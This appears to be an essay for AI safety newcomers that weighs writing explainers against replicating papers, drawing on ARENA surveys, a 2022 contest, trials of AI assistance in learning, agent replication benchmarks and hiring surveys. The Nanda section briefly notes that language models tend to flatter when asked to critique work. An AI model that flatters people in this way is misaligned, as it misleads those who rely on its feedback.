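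The experiments give fairly good evidence that explaining material helps people understand and remember it, and some evidence that it does little for practical skills unless people also practise them. They don't show whether writing explainers or replicating papers makes someone a better researcher. Comparing effect sizes can't settle this either, because there is no comparable figure for replication, and each figure for explaining depends on what its control group did.

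### An experiment that would compare them

None of these studies assigned some people to write an explainer and others to replicate an experiment. A fair comparison would first test newcomers who can program and have finished an introductory course, then assign them at random to one exercise or the other. Everyone would work on the same paper for the same number of hours, say 80 over two weeks, with the same amount of mentoring. The paper would need working code and an argument worth explaining, so Wang and colleagues' work on GPT-2 small might do if few participants already knew it.

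The choice of test could easily decide the result. People who had just replicated a paper would probably do better at finding a planted bug, and people who had explained one might do better at finding a gap in an argument. The organisers should include both tests but announce in advance that the main outcome is a task neither group has practised. For example, participants could spend a week investigating a new question about a different model, and experienced researchers could judge the results without knowing who had done which exercise.

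The organisers would also have to count people who gave up. A software conflict that stalls a replication for 30 hours may drive away the weaker programmers. If the analysis included only those who finished, replication would look better than it is.

Detecting a realistic difference would take a lot of people. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size g at the usual threshold for statistical significance, each group needs roughly 16/g² participants, or about 178 for an effect of 0.3. A course with 30 participants, split into two groups of 15, could reliably detect only effects of about 1 or more, much larger than most of those found for explaining. The organisers could use the test at the start to adjust for differences in ability. If its scores had a correlation of 0.7 with the final ones, they would need about half as many people.

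After the main test, the groups could swap exercises, using a second paper, and take another test two weeks later. This would show whether the order matters, and it would make it easier to recruit people who wanted to do a particular exercise, since everyone would eventually do both. Several courses could pool their participants to get enough people, provided each course assigned its own participants at random. To learn about research careers, the organisers would have to compare the groups' later work before the swap made their experience too similar, or leave some participants out of the swap and follow them for a year or two.

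## What happened to people who took replication courses or wrote explainers

Without an experiment like that, the next best evidence is what happened to people who have already done one of the exercises. ARENA surveys everyone who takes its course and publishes the answers. The organizers of the 2022 explainer contests and courses published much less about their participants.

### ARENA's self-ratings

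ARENA ran its eighth course, ARENA 8.0, in London from 25 May to 26 June 2026. It received 571 applications, and 26 of the 27 people who started the course finished it. Most of them weren't beginners. Twelve had a doctorate or were working towards one, and eight came from AI safety jobs or fellowships.

The first week was optional and covered the basics of neural networks. In the second week, participants learned interpretability techniques and reproduced results from well-known papers. The third week was on reinforcement learning and the fourth on evaluations, which test what language models can do and how they behave. Participants spent the last week on projects.

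They rated their own skills out of 10 before the first day and again on the last. The table compares their average ratings with those from ARENA's sixth course (autumn 2025) and seventh (early 2026).

| | ARENA 6.0 | ARENA 7.0 | ARENA 8.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applications | About 280 | About 370 | 571 |
| Participants | 27 | 29 | 26 |
| Identifying circuits | 4.2 to 7.9 | 4.2 to 8.7 | 4.3 to 7.9 |
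| Building a DQN agent | 4.2 to 7.6 | 6.1 to 9.3 | 3.3 to 7.9 |
| Reinforcement learning overall | 3.2 to 5.8 | 4.0 to 7.0 | 3.0 to 6.0 |
| Evaluations overall | 4.2 to 7.0 | 4.5 to 7.9 | 3.7 to 7.3 |
| Estimated weeks to learn the material alone | 10.8 | 9.4 | 9.6 |

In all three courses, ratings for building a DQN agent rose more than ratings for reinforcement learning as a whole. One possible reason, suggested by some ARENA 6.0 participants, is that they rated themselves too highly at the start because they didn't yet realize how much they didn't know, which made the rise look smaller than it was. A question about one task is less prone to this problem because it is clearer what being able to do the task means.

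ARENA later began asking participants at the end of the course how accurate their first self-ratings had been. In ARENA 7.0, about equal numbers thought they had rated themselves too high, too low and about right. In ARENA 8.0, most thought their ratings had been about right, and among the rest, more thought they had been too low than too high.

### How much time the course saved

ARENA 8.0 participants estimated that they would have needed 9.6 weeks on average to learn the material on their own. ARENA compares this with the five weeks of the course, but 9.6 is the sum of their estimates for the four taught weeks (2.6, 2.4, 3.3 and 1.3) and excludes the project week, so it is fairer to compare it with four weeks.

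A large rise in ratings doesn't mean that the course made a large difference. Of the subjects taught, evaluations had the biggest rise, from 3.7 to 7.3, but participants separately estimated that they could have learned that week's material alone in 1.3 weeks. Their rating for reinforcement learning rose less, but they thought that material would have taken them 3.3 weeks to learn alone.

These estimates also assume that people working alone would have finished. One participant said the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all, and that the course wasn't much faster than self-study. Another doubted they would have learned even a tenth of the material alone. Someone replicating a paper at home has no teaching assistant to ask and no partner expecting them to show up, so they shouldn't expect the same gains in the same time.

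### What ratings without a control group can show

The ratings are good evidence that participants felt more capable at the end. Some of that confidence was surely justified, since they had just built a DQN agent. But they built it with instructions, solutions and expert help available, so the ratings don't show whether they could build one from a paper.

The ratings also don't measure how much participants would have learned without the course. People who apply to ARENA and set aside five weeks for it would probably have studied something in that time anyway. Participants gave their final ratings to the people who had taught them, on the last day, when the material was still fresh.

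ARENA could get better evidence fairly easily, because it already gives applicants a coding test. It could set participants a practical task before and after the course, such as repairing a broken model, and pay some of the applicants it narrowly rejected to do the same. If the two groups were similar at the start, and participants improved by 30 points while the rejected applicants improved by 10, the course would account for about 20 of the 30 points.

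### Jobs

At the end of ARENA 8.0, six participants had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety starting within four months. All six had secured them before the course began, so the course can't have been the reason they were hired. After its fifth course, ARENA reported that eight participants had confirmed offers, and that most of them already had those offers when they arrived. They came largely because they thought the material would help them do the work better.

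Another six participants in ARENA 8.0 were applying for particular jobs, and two of these applications had come about through being at the course or in the shared office that hosts it. ARENA calls those two "counterfactual placements", meaning they wouldn't have happened without the course. The term is premature, because neither application had led to a job yet. Of the remaining participants, eight were actively looking for jobs in AI safety, five planned to, and one was heading for a neighbouring field.

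The final survey takes place on the last day of the course, so it can't show who found a job later or whether anyone went on to do good research.

### Should ARENA teach exercises or run research sprints?

In *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* (2026), Lovkush Agarwal argued that the course trains the wrong skills. He had taken ARENA and then worked on it as a teaching assistant, and was now a research manager at MATS. ARENA's exercises are small and self-contained, with right answers that automatic tests can check, but researchers have to design their own experiments, set up their own computing and decide what to do when nobody knows the answer.

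He proposed four one-week research projects, on interpretability, evaluations, fine-tuning and a topic of the participant's choice. An optional week beforehand would teach practical matters such as estimating how much computing power a project needs. Applicants would have to know ARENA's existing material, and fellows from programmes such as MATS would mentor participants for a week at a time.

Agarwal also claimed that ARENA works mainly as a signal, meaning that other programmes treat a place on the course as evidence of ability, whether or not the course improved it. He noted that many participants had done AI safety research before they arrived. He also noted that at least four people who took ARBOx, a two-week version of the course in Oxford, had gone on to selective fellowships, which made him wonder what ARENA's extra three weeks added.

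James Hindmarch, ARENA's programme lead, who posts as JamesH, thought this evidence was weak. He argued that the success of people from ARBOx could just as well mean that finishing a structured course makes somebody a better applicant. Agarwal replied that "signaling" might be the wrong word. He suspected that those four people would have had a very good chance of a fellowship without ARBOx, because all these programmes select for similar qualities.

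The number of graduates who succeed doesn't show whether a course helped them, or how. Suppose a course admits 25 people who would each have had a 40% chance of getting a fellowship without it, and 12 of them get one. About ten would have got one anyway. The course might have helped the other two, either by teaching them something or by improving their CVs.

Hindmarch said that ARENA had looked at applicants near the cutoff for acceptance and found that attending had an effect on this group. This is the right comparison, but ARENA hasn't published the analysis, and he conceded that the effect might come from the signal that attending sends.

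James Lester, the president of the Oxford AI Safety Initiative, who has worked on ARBOx's admissions and evaluation, called the signalling story "at best incomplete". ARBOx participants gave an average score of 9.15 out of 10 when asked whether it had helped them develop technical skills, and much lower scores to statements about signalling. But people who have just finished a course can't easily know how it will affect their applications. Lester warned that such surveys can mislead, and said that ARBOx was following up with participants after six months.

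A former participant who posts as sturb was more sceptical than the participants surveyed. Sturb had enjoyed ARENA and thought most people in AI safety would gain from attending, but said that solving its exercises had not led to significantly better research. For sturb, the most valuable things were confidence, the validation of getting in, and contact with other people. When ARENA 8.0 participants named the most valuable thing they had gained, they mentioned machine-learning skills and knowledge 18 times and personal connections 12 times. Timing may explain part of the difference, because these participants answered on the last day, while sturb wrote after completing MATS and finding out which skills research required. Sturb is only one person, but ARENA could easily ask all participants the same question a year after they finish.

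The two sides disagreed less about the proposal than it first seemed. Hindmarch expected four weeks of research projects to teach more than the present course if participants already knew the material. He doubted that enough people would qualify, because most struggle to work through the material alone, and noted that many programmes already offer research projects while fewer teach the basics. Agarwal thought most people who get into ARENA could manage the projects without taking the course first. That may be true of the eight people in ARENA 8.0 who came from AI safety work, but it seems less likely for the whole group, whose members rated themselves 4.3 on average at identifying circuits at the start.

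ARENA 8.0 kept the weekly exercises and also ran a hackathon, which gave participants a second chance to do a short project of their own. Several participants who wanted a longer course asked for more time on projects.

Nobody in the exchange had compared the two formats, and Agarwal and Hindmarch both said this would be hard. The argument still helps a newcomer decide how many exercises to do before trying a replication without a guide. Agarwal thought a minority of ARENA's notebooks contain most of its value. During the interpretability week he had worked on only two of the five large notebooks, but as a teaching assistant he could help people with the others after skimming them. ARBOx's schedule follows the same idea. Its second course spent a week on image networks, transformers (the design behind today's language models) and interpretability, including Wang and colleagues' circuit, then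 two days on reinforcement learning and three on a project. Of the 19 participants who answered its survey, 14 were happy with the length and five wanted more time.

### The explainer contest of 2022

EA UC Berkeley, a student group, launched a contest for explainers of alignment research in April 2022, within weeks of Wentworth's call for people to write them. The contest was open to any university student and offered prizes of up to $2,500.

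The contest drew 48 entries from 26 universities. 165 people had filled in a form to say they were interested, but some entrants may not have been among them, so at most 29% of the 165 entered. Only one of ARENA's 27 participants dropped out, but ARENA had chosen them carefully and housed them in London, whereas anybody could fill in the contest's form in a minute. The contest also closed on 20 May, when many students had exams.

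Five people who worked in alignment judged the contest, with two scoring each entry. They gave marks for depth of understanding, clarity, length, originality and accessibility. They didn't score accuracy separately, though they could presumably deduct marks for errors under depth of understanding. In 19 cases, both judges rated the entry above their own average. The contest awarded 17 prizes.

Adam Khoja won with an explainer of Wentworth's research programme on selection theorems, which are meant to show what kinds of agent a process such as evolution or training will tend to produce. Gabriel Wu came second for explaining a paper on universal adversarial perturbations, small changes that make an image classifier mislabel almost any picture they are added to. When the organiser asked for feedback afterwards, Wentworth said the winner was at about the right level for SERI MATS, as the MATS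 fellowship was then called.

This is the most direct evidence that an explainer can reveal research ability, but it concerns only the best of 48 entries. Khoja had also chosen a subject on which Wentworth was the ideal judge, an advantage Kwa didn't have with his bounty's funder.

The contest clearly worked as a way to find people. Most of the entrants from Berkeley had never had contact with the student group, and one of them won $500. People who ran events asked the organiser for the winners' details so they could invite them. The contest took the organiser 60 to 80 hours and other people about 70 hours in total. But she wrote her account two months after the deadline, too early to know what the entrants would go on to do.

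One of the $500 winners was a Cambridge student, apparently Callum McDougall. Later that year McDougall helped lead a course on writing explainers, and he went on to found ARENA. His career shows that someone can start with explainers and still move into empirical work, but one career isn't enough to establish that the explainers helped.

### Courses on writing explainers

McDougall helped to lead the Distillation for Alignment Practicum. Its organisers had begun planning it around the time of Wentworth's call, and rebuilt it from scratch on his advice. *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* (2022) describes a six-week trial starting in September, with three to five groups of three or four people, each with a facilitator. That would have meant nine to 20 participants, fewer than a typical ARENA course.

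In the first week, participants would discuss what makes an explainer useful. In the second, they would study how successful researchers write and why certain foundational papers were so compelling. They would work on understanding their chosen source in the third week, produce a rough version by the end of the fourth and finish it in the fifth. In the last week, they would compare the result with the ideas they had started with. The organisers admitted they weren't sure what makes an explainer great.

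An applicant thought this was too much theory too soon, and suggested that participants write something short in the first week, get feedback and revise it. The objection seems right, because under the original plan a participant would finish only one explainer and have little time left to apply what they learned from it. This applicant also illustrates how the two exercises overlap. They were already writing an explainer of DQN, which ARENA participants build in code, and they regarded explaining as a fallback if they couldn't become a research engineer.

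The announcement shows only what the organisers intended. It has no data on how many people finished, whether their second drafts were better than their first, or what they did next.

SERI MATS also used explainers as an exercise. In July 2022, one participant posted an explainer of Evan Hubinger's "training stories", a framework for explaining why a training method should produce a safe system. As with the practicum, there is little public information about how the exercise affected participants. Even a list of who later worked in alignment would be hard to interpret, because MATS participants also had mentors and did their own research.

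### How readers judged the results

One LessWrong commenter wrote that some of the explainers that followed *Call For Distillers* were great but many were "kinda meh", and admitted to flinching at the word "distillation" in a title. The commenter had sometimes encouraged people to write explainers to learn, and still thought this was reasonable. But most of the people who took the advice weren't skilled yet, so good explainers became harder to find. Wentworth had asked for people who would invest in explaining as a skill, but contests and exercises mostly produced single explainers by people who then moved on.

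Another commenter, who studied how science progressed in the past, said that most of the explainers they had seen on the site, including a fair number of their own, had been useful as a learning exercise but "completely useless for most other people".

Both commenters gave impressions without counting anything. Readers' points suggest that results varied a lot. *Finite Factored Sets in Pictures*, an illustrated explainer from December 2022, received 174 points, while the SERI MATS explainer of Hubinger's framework received 15. Points partly measure a subject's popularity, so they are a poor guide to how much anyone learned.

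The second commenter was responding to a critic of the contest, who thought that almost nobody knows how to produce good explanations reliably. The critic said that bright school pupils write terrible mathematical proofs and terrible explanations, and that a university course will teach them to write good proofs but no equivalent course exists for explanations. If so, prizes and encouragement will mostly produce more mediocre explainers. Wentworth broadly agreed. He said that his call had been worth writing because it took him little effort, but that it hadn't addressed the main obstacle.

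He was more hopeful about the future because explainers are easy to test on readers. He also thought great explainers should be easy to recognise, even for people who know little about the subject. He thought the main danger was that readers may believe they understand something when they don't, and suggested they guard against this by using what they have learned.

Both commenters thought that writing a weak explainer is a sensible way to learn, but doubted whether anyone else should read it. A newcomer who writes mainly to learn could therefore show the first attempt to two or three people, and publish a later one if those readers found it useful.

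### Why there is more evidence about courses

ARENA has paid staff, a grant and a new group of participants every few months, so it has the means and a reason to survey them. Students ran the contest, and the practicum was a trial run. The difference in how much the three published is therefore very weak evidence of which exercise works better. ARENA's figures also reflect much more than replication, since participants had lectures, partners, expert help and five weeks in an office full of AI safety researchers.

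The contest would be the easiest of these programmes to follow up, because it had a list of entrants and two judges scored each entry. Somebody could look up where all 48 people are now and check whether those with higher scores were more likely to end up in alignment research. A strong relationship would suggest that explainers are good evidence of ability, but it wouldn't show that writing one had made anybody better at research.

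## How AI assistance changes what is learned

The judges of the 2022 contest could reasonably assume that a student who explained selection theorems clearly had understood them. That assumption is no longer safe, because a language model can draft a readable explainer in minutes. Similarly, a coding agent, which writes and runs code and reacts to the output, can reimplement many experiments. A newcomer can therefore finish four weeks with a clear post or a plot that matches the original paper's, but have learned very little from making it.

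The same gap between what people produce with help and what they can do alone appears in simple tasks. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases and could ask an AI for help only in the second. They did better with the AI than they did without it afterwards. In the last phase, those who had asked for help got 3.42 items right per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, so the difference doesn't prove that the help did harm.

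### What agents can replicate

PaperBench (2025) tested whether agents could replicate 20 machine-learning papers without the authors' code. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) used 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference. For each paper, they set in advance which result the agent had to reproduce, how close it had to get and how much processor time it could use. They tested four agents, and the table gives the best success rate for each kind of paper.

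| What the paper's authors released | Best agent's success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 27% |
| Data, but no code | 15% |

The agents did worst when they had to write the code themselves. Raff reimplemented 162 of the 255 papers he tried, or 64%. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because his papers were different and he had far more time. But agents can't yet replicate whatever paper a newcomer gives them.

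These rates probably understate what a newcomer could get from an agent. Salunkhe and colleagues didn't test any models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and they gave each agent only one attempt per paper. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of the available processor time, so some might have succeeded if a person had told the agent to keep going. Newcomers also tend to pick famous papers. Wang and colleagues' work on GPT-2 small would probably be much easier for an agent to replicate than a typical NeurIPS paper, because several people have published worked solutions.

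The agents' most common mistake, made in 63 of 400 runs, was to implement the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Someone who delegates a replication to an agent still needs the habit of reproducing a known number first, but has fewer chances to develop it.

### A trial with programmers

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how delegating to AI affects learning. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. One printed each passing second while other functions ran, and the other retrieved records and handled missing ones. Half of the participants, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took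 a quiz without AI.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. (In the paper, the gap is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The effect size was 0.74, larger than most of the effect sizes for explaining. The gap was widest on questions about debugging. Participants without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think that is why this group learned more. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

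Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings to see how people used the assistant.

| What participants did with the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
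| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%. The 12 in the last three averaged about 69%, about the same as people who had no assistant. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and better programmers may ask better questions. The groups are also tiny, so the last method's 86% is no reason to prefer it over the two above it.

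The third row matters most for replication, where much of the practice comes from debugging. People who kept asking the assistant to find their mistakes had the lowest scores and took the longest.

The trial lasted about an hour, and the quiz came straight after the programming, so the trial can't show what happens over a month. The assistant was a chatbot running GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from agents that need fewer instructions.

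A newcomer who decides to work without AI may find it hard to stick to that decision. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people in the group without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter did, despite stricter warnings.

### Trials on essays and summaries

AI seems to do less harm when the task is to learn and write about a subject. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay of about 500 words. Students in randomly chosen rooms could use AI. Everyone then took a test without AI, and about a week later took another test and wrote a second essay, also without AI.

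Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test, an effect size of 0.28. Cheating may explain some of this gap, since more of them broke the test rules, and excluding those who admitted it reduces the effect size to 0.15. A week later, when nobody appears to have cheated, they were still 3.9 points ahead (an effect size of 0.21), though that gap could be due to chance.

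The two trials may have had different results because their participants had different incentives. Shen and Tamkin paid programmers a flat fee and told them to work as fast as they could, which encouraged them to let the assistant do the task. Contractor and Reyes gave all their students the same time limit and awarded lottery tickets for doing well on tests and essays. The students with AI spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching. A newcomer who uses AI to finish an explainer early is more like the programmers, while one who uses the saved time to study the source is more like the students.

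What students asked the AI to do also seems to have mattered. About 9% of those who used AI had it do the work for them. Their first essays scored 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI, but their second essays scored slightly below. This group probably contained only six or seven people, and they chose to delegate rather than being assigned to.

Better evidence comes from six experiments that Contractor and Reyes review, in which researchers randomly steered some learners towards using an AI tool to help with their own work. This raised later test scores in four of the six, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. One of the four involved about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that unrestricted access to GPT-4 improved these students' practice results by 48% but lowered their later exam results by 17%, compared with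 students who had no access. Students whose chatbot withheld answers did better afterwards than those with the unrestricted version.

Relying on an assistant may also make people give up sooner. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems, some with an AI that the researchers removed without warning before the last three problems. Those who had used the AI did worse on those three and were less persistent than people who had worked alone throughout. Replicating a paper is very different from doing fractions for a few minutes, but it can also require persistence, as it did when Rahtz spent months finding one bug.

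Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun studied a task closer to writing an explainer. Participants read about a topic, either in a chatbot's summary or through ordinary web links, and then wrote advice about it. According to Gizmodo, those who read summaries wrote shorter and more generic advice, and their knowledge was shallower even when both groups saw the same facts. Adding links to the summaries didn't help much. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow* reports that only about a quarter of the roughly 800 people offered links clicked on any. Someone who writes an explainer from a model's summary of a paper could easily skip the paper in the same way, and would then be unlikely to notice an assumption the summary left out.

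### Which steps to delegate

None of these trials involved writing a full explainer or replicating a paper, so the ratings in this table are inferences from their results and from the steps described earlier.

| Exercise | Step | What delegating it removes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explainer | Reconstructing the argument | Practice, since the attempt exposes what the writer can't derive |
| Explainer | Inventing an example | Practice at testing the claim |
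| Explainer | Writing the first draft | Mostly practice |
| Explainer | Formatting equations and drawing diagrams | Mostly drudgery, once the writer has decided what to show |
| Replication | Installing software and fetching data | Mostly drudgery |
| Replication | Predicting the result | Practice |
| Replication | Writing the central experiment | Practice |
| Replication | Writing code for plots | Drudgery |
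| Replication | Finding bugs | Practice |
| Replication | Explaining a mismatch with the paper | Practice |
| Replication | Repeating a working test on more data | Drudgery |

Some of the drudgery is part of a research engineer's job, so someone who wants that job should set up at least one experiment without an agent.

Whether a step is worth delegating can depend on what the newcomer asks for. A writer who asks a model to illustrate Wentworth's argument may get another restaurant example, which makes the argument clearer but leaves the gap in step 1 hidden. Asking instead for a set of options where step 1 fails may turn up something like the street seller's newspapers. The writer would learn about the mixing condition from that answer, but only finding it without help gives practice at finding missing conditions. A sensible compromise is to search for an hour before asking.

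The writer misses much less learning by delegating the code for such a test, because the useful part is suspecting that a well-known result might need checking. Once they have decided to try step 1 on random payoffs, a model can write the program in a minute.

A student replicating a paper could ask for a hint about where to look instead of a fix. For example, mixing sentences of different lengths causes the blank-token error. If an agent corrects it before the student sees the misleading average, the student never finds out that a wrong number can look reasonable. The agent could instead suggest printing the token at the position the code reads, leaving the student to work out what went wrong.

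Newcomers also need a way to check what they have learned, because their own impression may be unreliable. Contractor and Reyes found that access to AI raised test scores but had no detectable effect on how much students thought they knew. A student could try to rewrite the patching experiment from an empty file, without help, a week after finishing it, and a writer could try to derive the explainer's argument on paper.

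### Nanda's working rules

Nanda made a similar distinction in his September 2025 guide, before Shen and Tamkin published their results. He tells people to use language models heavily when writing research code. But when the aim is to learn, as in ARENA's exercises, he tells them to use a model only as a tutor in a browser window and never to copy its code. He advises people learning a new library to try first and ask for help when stuck.

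For reading, he recommends summarising a paper in one's own words and asking a model to criticise the summary. Because models tend to flatter, he suggests telling the model that somebody else wrote the summary and that it seems wrong. This could also help with a draft explainer, but a model told to expect mistakes may invent some, so the writer has to check each criticism against the source. He also advises asking a model for feedback on prose but not letting it write the piece.

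He is stricter when other people will rely on the result. If a model wrote most of the code for an important experiment, he recommends reimplementing the experiment by hand before writing it up, in case the code has bugs. Given RECLAIM's failure rates, this small replication of one's own work still seems worth doing.

Nanda expected his advice on learning with models to go out of date quickly. In December 2025 he added links to newer posts about which research to pursue, but the advice on models is still dated September. The products he recommends have changed since then. He preferred a code editor with a built-in model to a more independent agent, partly because the editor made the model's code easier to read. Agents can now do much more without supervision, so that preference may no longer make sense for routine research. The rule against copying code while learning has held up better,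 since it depends on how people learn.

### What the agents couldn't do

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the whole research process. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model for tables of data is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credit and additional processor time to produce a paper. The original authors reviewed and rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

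The AI agents completed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' first ideas also resembled the authors' own.

But the agents abandoned those ideas after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded that none could work, which one of the original authors, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap". AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults during the work, but the agents mostly added caveats and kept their basic approach. Both finished with more than half their model credit unspent.

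They also explained their work badly. Kirgis and colleagues found the first versions so hard to follow that they asked for clearer ones, and the reviewers still complained about the writing. This shows that a system can run hundreds of experiments and still fail to tell readers which results matter. Explaining somebody else's finished paper is easier, so the failure doesn't show that models write poor explainers.

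Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written what they were reading. They had also spent months on their own answers, which may have made them less open to a different approach. A repeat of one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better.

For now, the scarcer human skill seems to be judging whether the evidence answers the question, including whether a failed test was good enough to rule out an idea. Neither writing explainers nor replicating papers fully trains this skill. But if an agent cuts the set-up time for a replication from a week to a day, a newcomer can spend the days saved on an extension, where they have to interpret results that nobody has interpreted before.

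Newcomers can also use the failed papers for practice. Kirgis and colleagues have published the expert reviews, along with the agent's paper and logs for the question about personas. A newcomer could read that paper, write a review that identifies its worst flaw, and compare that review with the expert's. This would take about a day and give feedback on a kind of judgement that researchers usually have to wait weeks to test. The expert may be wrong too, but a newcomer who found the paper convincing would learn something from the disagreement.

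## How employers and mentors judge the two kinds of work

A newcomer can link to a replication or an explainer in an application or an email. Whoever opens the link may have only a few minutes to guess from the work how the newcomer would do in a job or fellowship. Reviewing a failed paper can improve a newcomer's judgement, but it produces little that an employer would look at.

Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, writes in his guide that hiring managers make uncertain decisions with little information, while every applicant tries to look like a perfect fit. Managers therefore rely on evidence that is hard to fake.

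### What a first project can reveal

Employers and mentors mostly want to know whether an applicant can do technical work, use good judgment, work independently and explain things clearly. The entries in this table are inferences from what writing explainers and replicating papers involve.

| Quality | Evidence from a replication | Evidence from an explainer | How an applicant could fake or borrow it |
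| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical execution | Working code and a result that matches the paper | Little, unless the source is mathematical | Copy a published solution or have an agent write the code |
| Judgement | How the applicant handled a mismatch or chose an extension | Which assumptions the applicant questioned | Repeat criticisms that someone else has made |
| Independence | Getting unstuck without a solution notebook | Choosing and checking the source alone | Leave out the help they had |
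| Clarity | Only the write-up | The whole text | Have a model write it |

Independence is especially hard to judge from a finished project. Suppose two students each publish code that gives a logit difference of 3.55 for GPT-2 small. One copied a notebook and the other spent a day tracking down a blank-token error, but their code may look almost the same. The second student can show the difference by describing the bug and how they found it, although someone could also use a language model to make up such a description.

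A short conversation is a better check of whether an applicant understands the work. An interviewer could ask the replicator why Wang and colleagues replaced an attention head's output with an average, or ask someone who explained Wentworth's argument whether the street seller should ever stock newspapers. Someone who had only supervised a model doing the work would probably struggle with the follow-up questions. But the interviewer has to choose to spend that time, and most applicants never get an interview.

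### What hiring managers told MATS

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. The main constraint they described was a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise junior ones. Even an organisation with enough money can't take on many juniors if nobody has time to mentor them. It therefore looks for people who need little supervision, and it can tolerate few mistakes.

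These organisations most trusted their own experience of working with an applicant, or a strong endorsement from a colleague who had worked with them. Teichman reports that they learned much more from this than from credentials, interviews or even publications. They also needed to know the referee's standards. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references because, as one interviewee put it, every professor calls their students brilliant.

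A newcomer who writes an explainer or replicates a paper alone has no one who observed the work and can vouch for them. Some interviewees thought that even a three-month fellowship was too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. An employer can learn much less from four weeks of unobserved work. Other interviewees wanted four-week work trials, which would let them screen four to five times as many candidates, but the employer would observe the work in those trials.

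Teichman sorts researchers into types. Iterators quickly run experiments within an existing research agenda, and technical organisations currently want them most. Connectors create new agendas. Amplifiers manage projects, support other researchers and turn technical work into action, especially in policy.

A replication is better evidence than an explainer that someone can do an Iterator's job, since it involves implementing someone else's idea and getting it to work. But most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more routine execution. Organisations also expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. In a comment on the report, Teichman said that AI companies now want someone closer to a mix of Iterator and Connector, or at least Iterators with "extreme research taste".

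This forecast matters because someone doing a first project now may not apply for a permanent job for another year or two. It doesn't favour explainers, because explaining someone else's agenda clearly doesn't produce a new one. It makes a bare replication less valuable than one with a well-chosen extension. An explainer fits the Amplifier's work better, though managing projects requires much more than writing.

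The interviewees also said that junior engineers often accept AI-written code uncritically and end up with software that someone else has to rewrite. A replicator who can point to a mistake they caught in an agent's code therefore has something useful to show.

Teichman calls the report a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study, and it doesn't count how many people made each point. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field. It also has an interest in the finding about references, because it runs a fellowship that supplies the kind the interviewees valued. The report's forecasts are also uncertain. When a commenter asked how well the 2024 edition's predictions had held up, Teichman replied that MATS hadn't specifically assessed them.

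The report doesn't mention replications or explainers. Its most relevant passages are a remark that bootcamp-style training in machine learning remains important and a list of skills that includes communicating across teams.

### Two broader surveys

80,000 Hours asked 38 leaders of AI safety organisations whom they expected to hire, how people could prepare for those jobs and which qualities were hardest to find (*Survey results*, 2025). Respondents strongly emphasised working in public. They suggested showing projects, writing posts and comments, making videos, and building useful things, because employers need to know that applicants can do the work and are proactive and reasonable.

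Both exercises fit that advice, but 80,000 Hours mentions neither by name and doesn't report how many respondents recommended each kind of output. The survey also covered far more than research, and the hardest people to find included chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI. Several respondents thought a short course or fellowship might be enough to prepare a talented person, or one with a few years of relevant experience, for a job, but they excluded technical research roles. So a would-be researcher can't tell how much of the advice to publish came from people who hire researchers.

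BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* (2026) reports conversations with more than ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. The managers had the most trouble finding people who cared about AI risk and could lead work independently. Applicants could prove themselves through years of professional experience or "a few impressive projects". Newcomers may find the second route encouraging, but it requires more than one four-week exercise.

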